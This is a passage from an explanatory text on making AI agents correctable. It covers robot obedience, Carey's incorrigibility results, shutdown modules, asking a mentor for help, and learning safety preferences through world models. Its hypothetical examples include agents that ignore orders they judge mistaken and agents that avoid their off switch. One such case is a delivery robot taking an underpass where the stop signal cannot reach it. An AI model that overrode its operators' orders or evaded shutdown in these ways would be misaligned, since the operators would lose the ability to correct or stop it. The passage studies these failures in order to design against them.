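*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives repeated orders from a person. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does what it currently estimates is best, even if that differs from the order. If its model is right and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes.

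The result changes if the model leaves out something people care about. Suppose the delivery robot can travel at 0.5, 1 or 2 metres per second, and in its model, people either like or dislike speed in proportion to how fast the robot goes. The best speed is then always 2 or 0.5, never 1. If an operator who cares about both punctuality and nervous pedestrians orders 1, the robot treats the order as a mistake, even when it is repeated, and goes at another speed.

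Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models lacked some of those features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Including too many features in a robot's model of a person is therefore safer than including too few. For the delivery robot, adding a feature for how much it startles people would let its model explain the order to go at 1 metre per second.

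Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this is enough. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey points out that a system made safe this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Engineers therefore have to use approximations, which can contain the same mistakes the off switch is meant to catch.

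Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys unconditionally at first, for ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often its model would have led it to take the ordered action. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test can miss an error in how the robot represents actions. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carries out the bad one. Suppose the delivery robot's software records both "stop" and "slow down" as "brake", but whenever the robot itself chooses to brake, it only slows down. During the trial period it predicts every braking order correctly. Once it acts on its own judgement, if an operator orders it to stop, it will slow down and carry on.

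### Building in obedience

The alternative is to make the agent obey a shutdown order whatever its model predicts. Carey tested this idea in a series of small games. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs in the agent's reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads the agent to take an action that loses people 50 points. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers people's average score by 2.5 points. Nothing in the game earns them more than 2 points, so they lose on average unless they can stop the faulty agent.

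| Design | What the faulty agent does | Best average for people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides whether to obey the shutdown order | Carries on | Below 0 |
| Agent must obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Agent must obey, but can avoid the place where the order works | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| Agent also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct agent | 0 |
| Agent gets compensation for shutting down, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
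| Agent gets compensation for shutting down, and avoidance pays a little | Avoids it | Below 0 |

In the last two designs, the compensation equals what the agent expects to lose by shutting down. This removes its reason to resist, but any small advantage from avoiding the switch is then enough to make the agent avoid it.

An agent doesn't need to be very capable to avoid its off switch. Suppose the delivery robot has a relay that cuts the motors when an operator sends a radio signal. One underpass has no reception, so operators can't interrupt a trip there. If the robot learns from its logs which routes get it to its destination on time, it may prefer the underpass without having any concept of an off switch.

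Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The agent should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module and some incentive to keep it. Like the Simplex monitor, the module would work even if the rest of the software were badly wrong. It would also be easier to specify than LeCun's guardrails, because it has to recognise an order rather than predict harm. On the delivery robot, the relay could cut the motors whenever it loses the signal, so the robot could not avoid shutdown by entering the underpass.

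A robot that follows every order also follows the mistaken ones. Milli and colleagues point out that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now. For safety, it makes sense to treat orders to stop differently from other orders, because obeying a mistaken one usually just makes the delivery robot's parcel late, while ignoring a justified one may get someone hurt.

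### Asking a mentor before doing something new

An off switch only helps if a person notices the problem. An agent could instead ask for help when it needs it, which would still require some human feedback, but perhaps not much.

A cautious learner may be unable to choose safely without help. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in its experience distinguishes them, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor (a person or trusted program that can choose an action when asked) solves the problem if the mentor knows which action leads to high reward.

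Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with an extreme form of pessimism. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It ranks its possible world models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they account for more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.
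3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's estimated result beats its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan is worth nothing in the worst case, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described that event to it. The proof uses a model that is identical to the real world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, the model fits the data as well as the truth does, so no observation can rule it out. As long as the agent still considers this model, its worst-case estimate of the reward after causing the event is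 zero.

Let $w$ be the initial probability of the true world model, and $c$ the twin's probability as a fraction of it. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 1% and $c$ is one tenth, keeping this chance below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999%. The agent would have to plan for the worst case across almost everything it considers possible. Like the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, the theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. The method is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and it gives no limit on how many questions the agent asks in a given time. It also doesn't protect against harm that has a precedent, such as hitting a pedestrian if a human driver once did so while recording the robot's data.

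### How many questions are enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't use a list of world models. They measure success by the probability of completing the whole task without an irreparable mistake, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

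The first result is negative. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for advice at a steady rate is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Advice about one section doesn't help with the others, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

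Human correction is more promising if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and advice carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition local generalization. For example, if the mentor considers 1 metre per second safe on a 3% slope, it should be nearly as safe on a 3.1% slope. Their algorithm lets an ordinary learner propose an action, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. The agent goes ahead if it finds one and otherwise asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. The learner makes few mistakes, and each one is small because the agent acts alone only in situations similar to those where it has had advice.

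With this method, both the total risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps that need a question approach zero as the task gets longer. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. The number of questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows what this implies if constant factors are ignored.

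| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Length of task at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ steps |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ steps |

If the delivery robot described each situation by speed, slope and payload alone, and made ten decisions a second, the task would have to last about 30 million years for the share to be 1%. These are worst-case figures, and real situations are far more repetitive. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and expect that initial recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. So asking for help works best as a supplement to good past data.

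### Knowing when to ask

The algorithm also needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains a major open problem. Internal warning signals are a poor substitute. On the slippery floor in the block-pushing experiment, a robot that asked for help whenever its predictors disagreed would have asked less often than usual.

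The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation. If a mopped floor looks dry, the robot would reuse the mentor's advice for dry floors. It could better tell wet floors from dry ones if its description of each corridor included the result of a brief braking test.

The robot can also ask for help after particular events, such as a collision with a pedestrian, even if they seem familiar. Such rules cover only events that somebody has listed. The robot also needs a safe way to wait for an answer. The theory assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts, but if an operator takes five seconds to reply, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 metres in the meantime. It has to stop first, and on a wet floor it may already be going too fast to stop safely.

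### Teaching preferences inside a world model

People can also correct an agent before it acts in the real world, by judging what it does in imagination. In July 2026, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with a simulated racing car that should cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

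1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives, which include some unsafe driving but no rewards.
2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes, and deliberately makes mistakes as well as driving well.
3. The person compares 500 pairs of short clips from those imagined drives, says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A reward model learns from the answers.
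4. The car plans with the world model and the reward model, with no further training.

The safety answers are the "justifications" in the title, and they count for more than ordinary preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the reward model gives two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

When both clips are safe, the training target is a probability of 0.75 for the preferred one, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1 points. When only one is safe, the target is 1, which no finite difference can reach, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. With the extra questions, an answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for a simple choice between the clips.

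In ten test drives per model, the car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and covered less track than the best preference-only car. A conventional reinforcement learning agent scored higher still, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning in the test environment. The only unsafe driving in DROPJ's training was in the original recordings.

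The method tolerated mistakes about style better than mistakes about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car's score fell somewhat, but the car still hardly touched the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method began to fail at around 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both answered, so careful labellers should have an error rate well below 15%.

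A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and people could give each hazard its own weight. Reducing the weight on collisions with cars from 1 to 0.98 also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. People who set such weights may therefore need to know how one kind of accident leads to another.

The researchers also changed the conditions after training, but report most of the results without figures. The car still drove well in the opposite direction and on a wider road. On a narrower road, the version with justifications tried to stay off the grass even when it barely fitted, while the version without them couldn't stay on the road unless the researchers adjusted its planner. With a world model trained on only 25 recordings, the version with justifications lost little performance, but with 10 recordings it could barely drive.

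Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both greatly reduced performance. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. The people had judged the clips correctly, but their answers fit both "stay on the road" and "stay on grey", because the road was grey in every clip. This is again the problem of one action fitting several motives, and more answers about the same kind of clip would not fix it.

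People can also judge only what the world model shows them. Two people looked at 600 pairs and both skipped 172 of them, some because the model had hallucinated and others because the right answer was unclear. A missing danger is harder to notice than a garbled one. If the delivery robot's recordings contain no wet floors, its imagined drives won't show it sliding towards a pedestrian, so nobody can mark that clip as unsafe. For small changes in conditions, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest collecting a handful of new real recordings and new human preferences, then updating both models.
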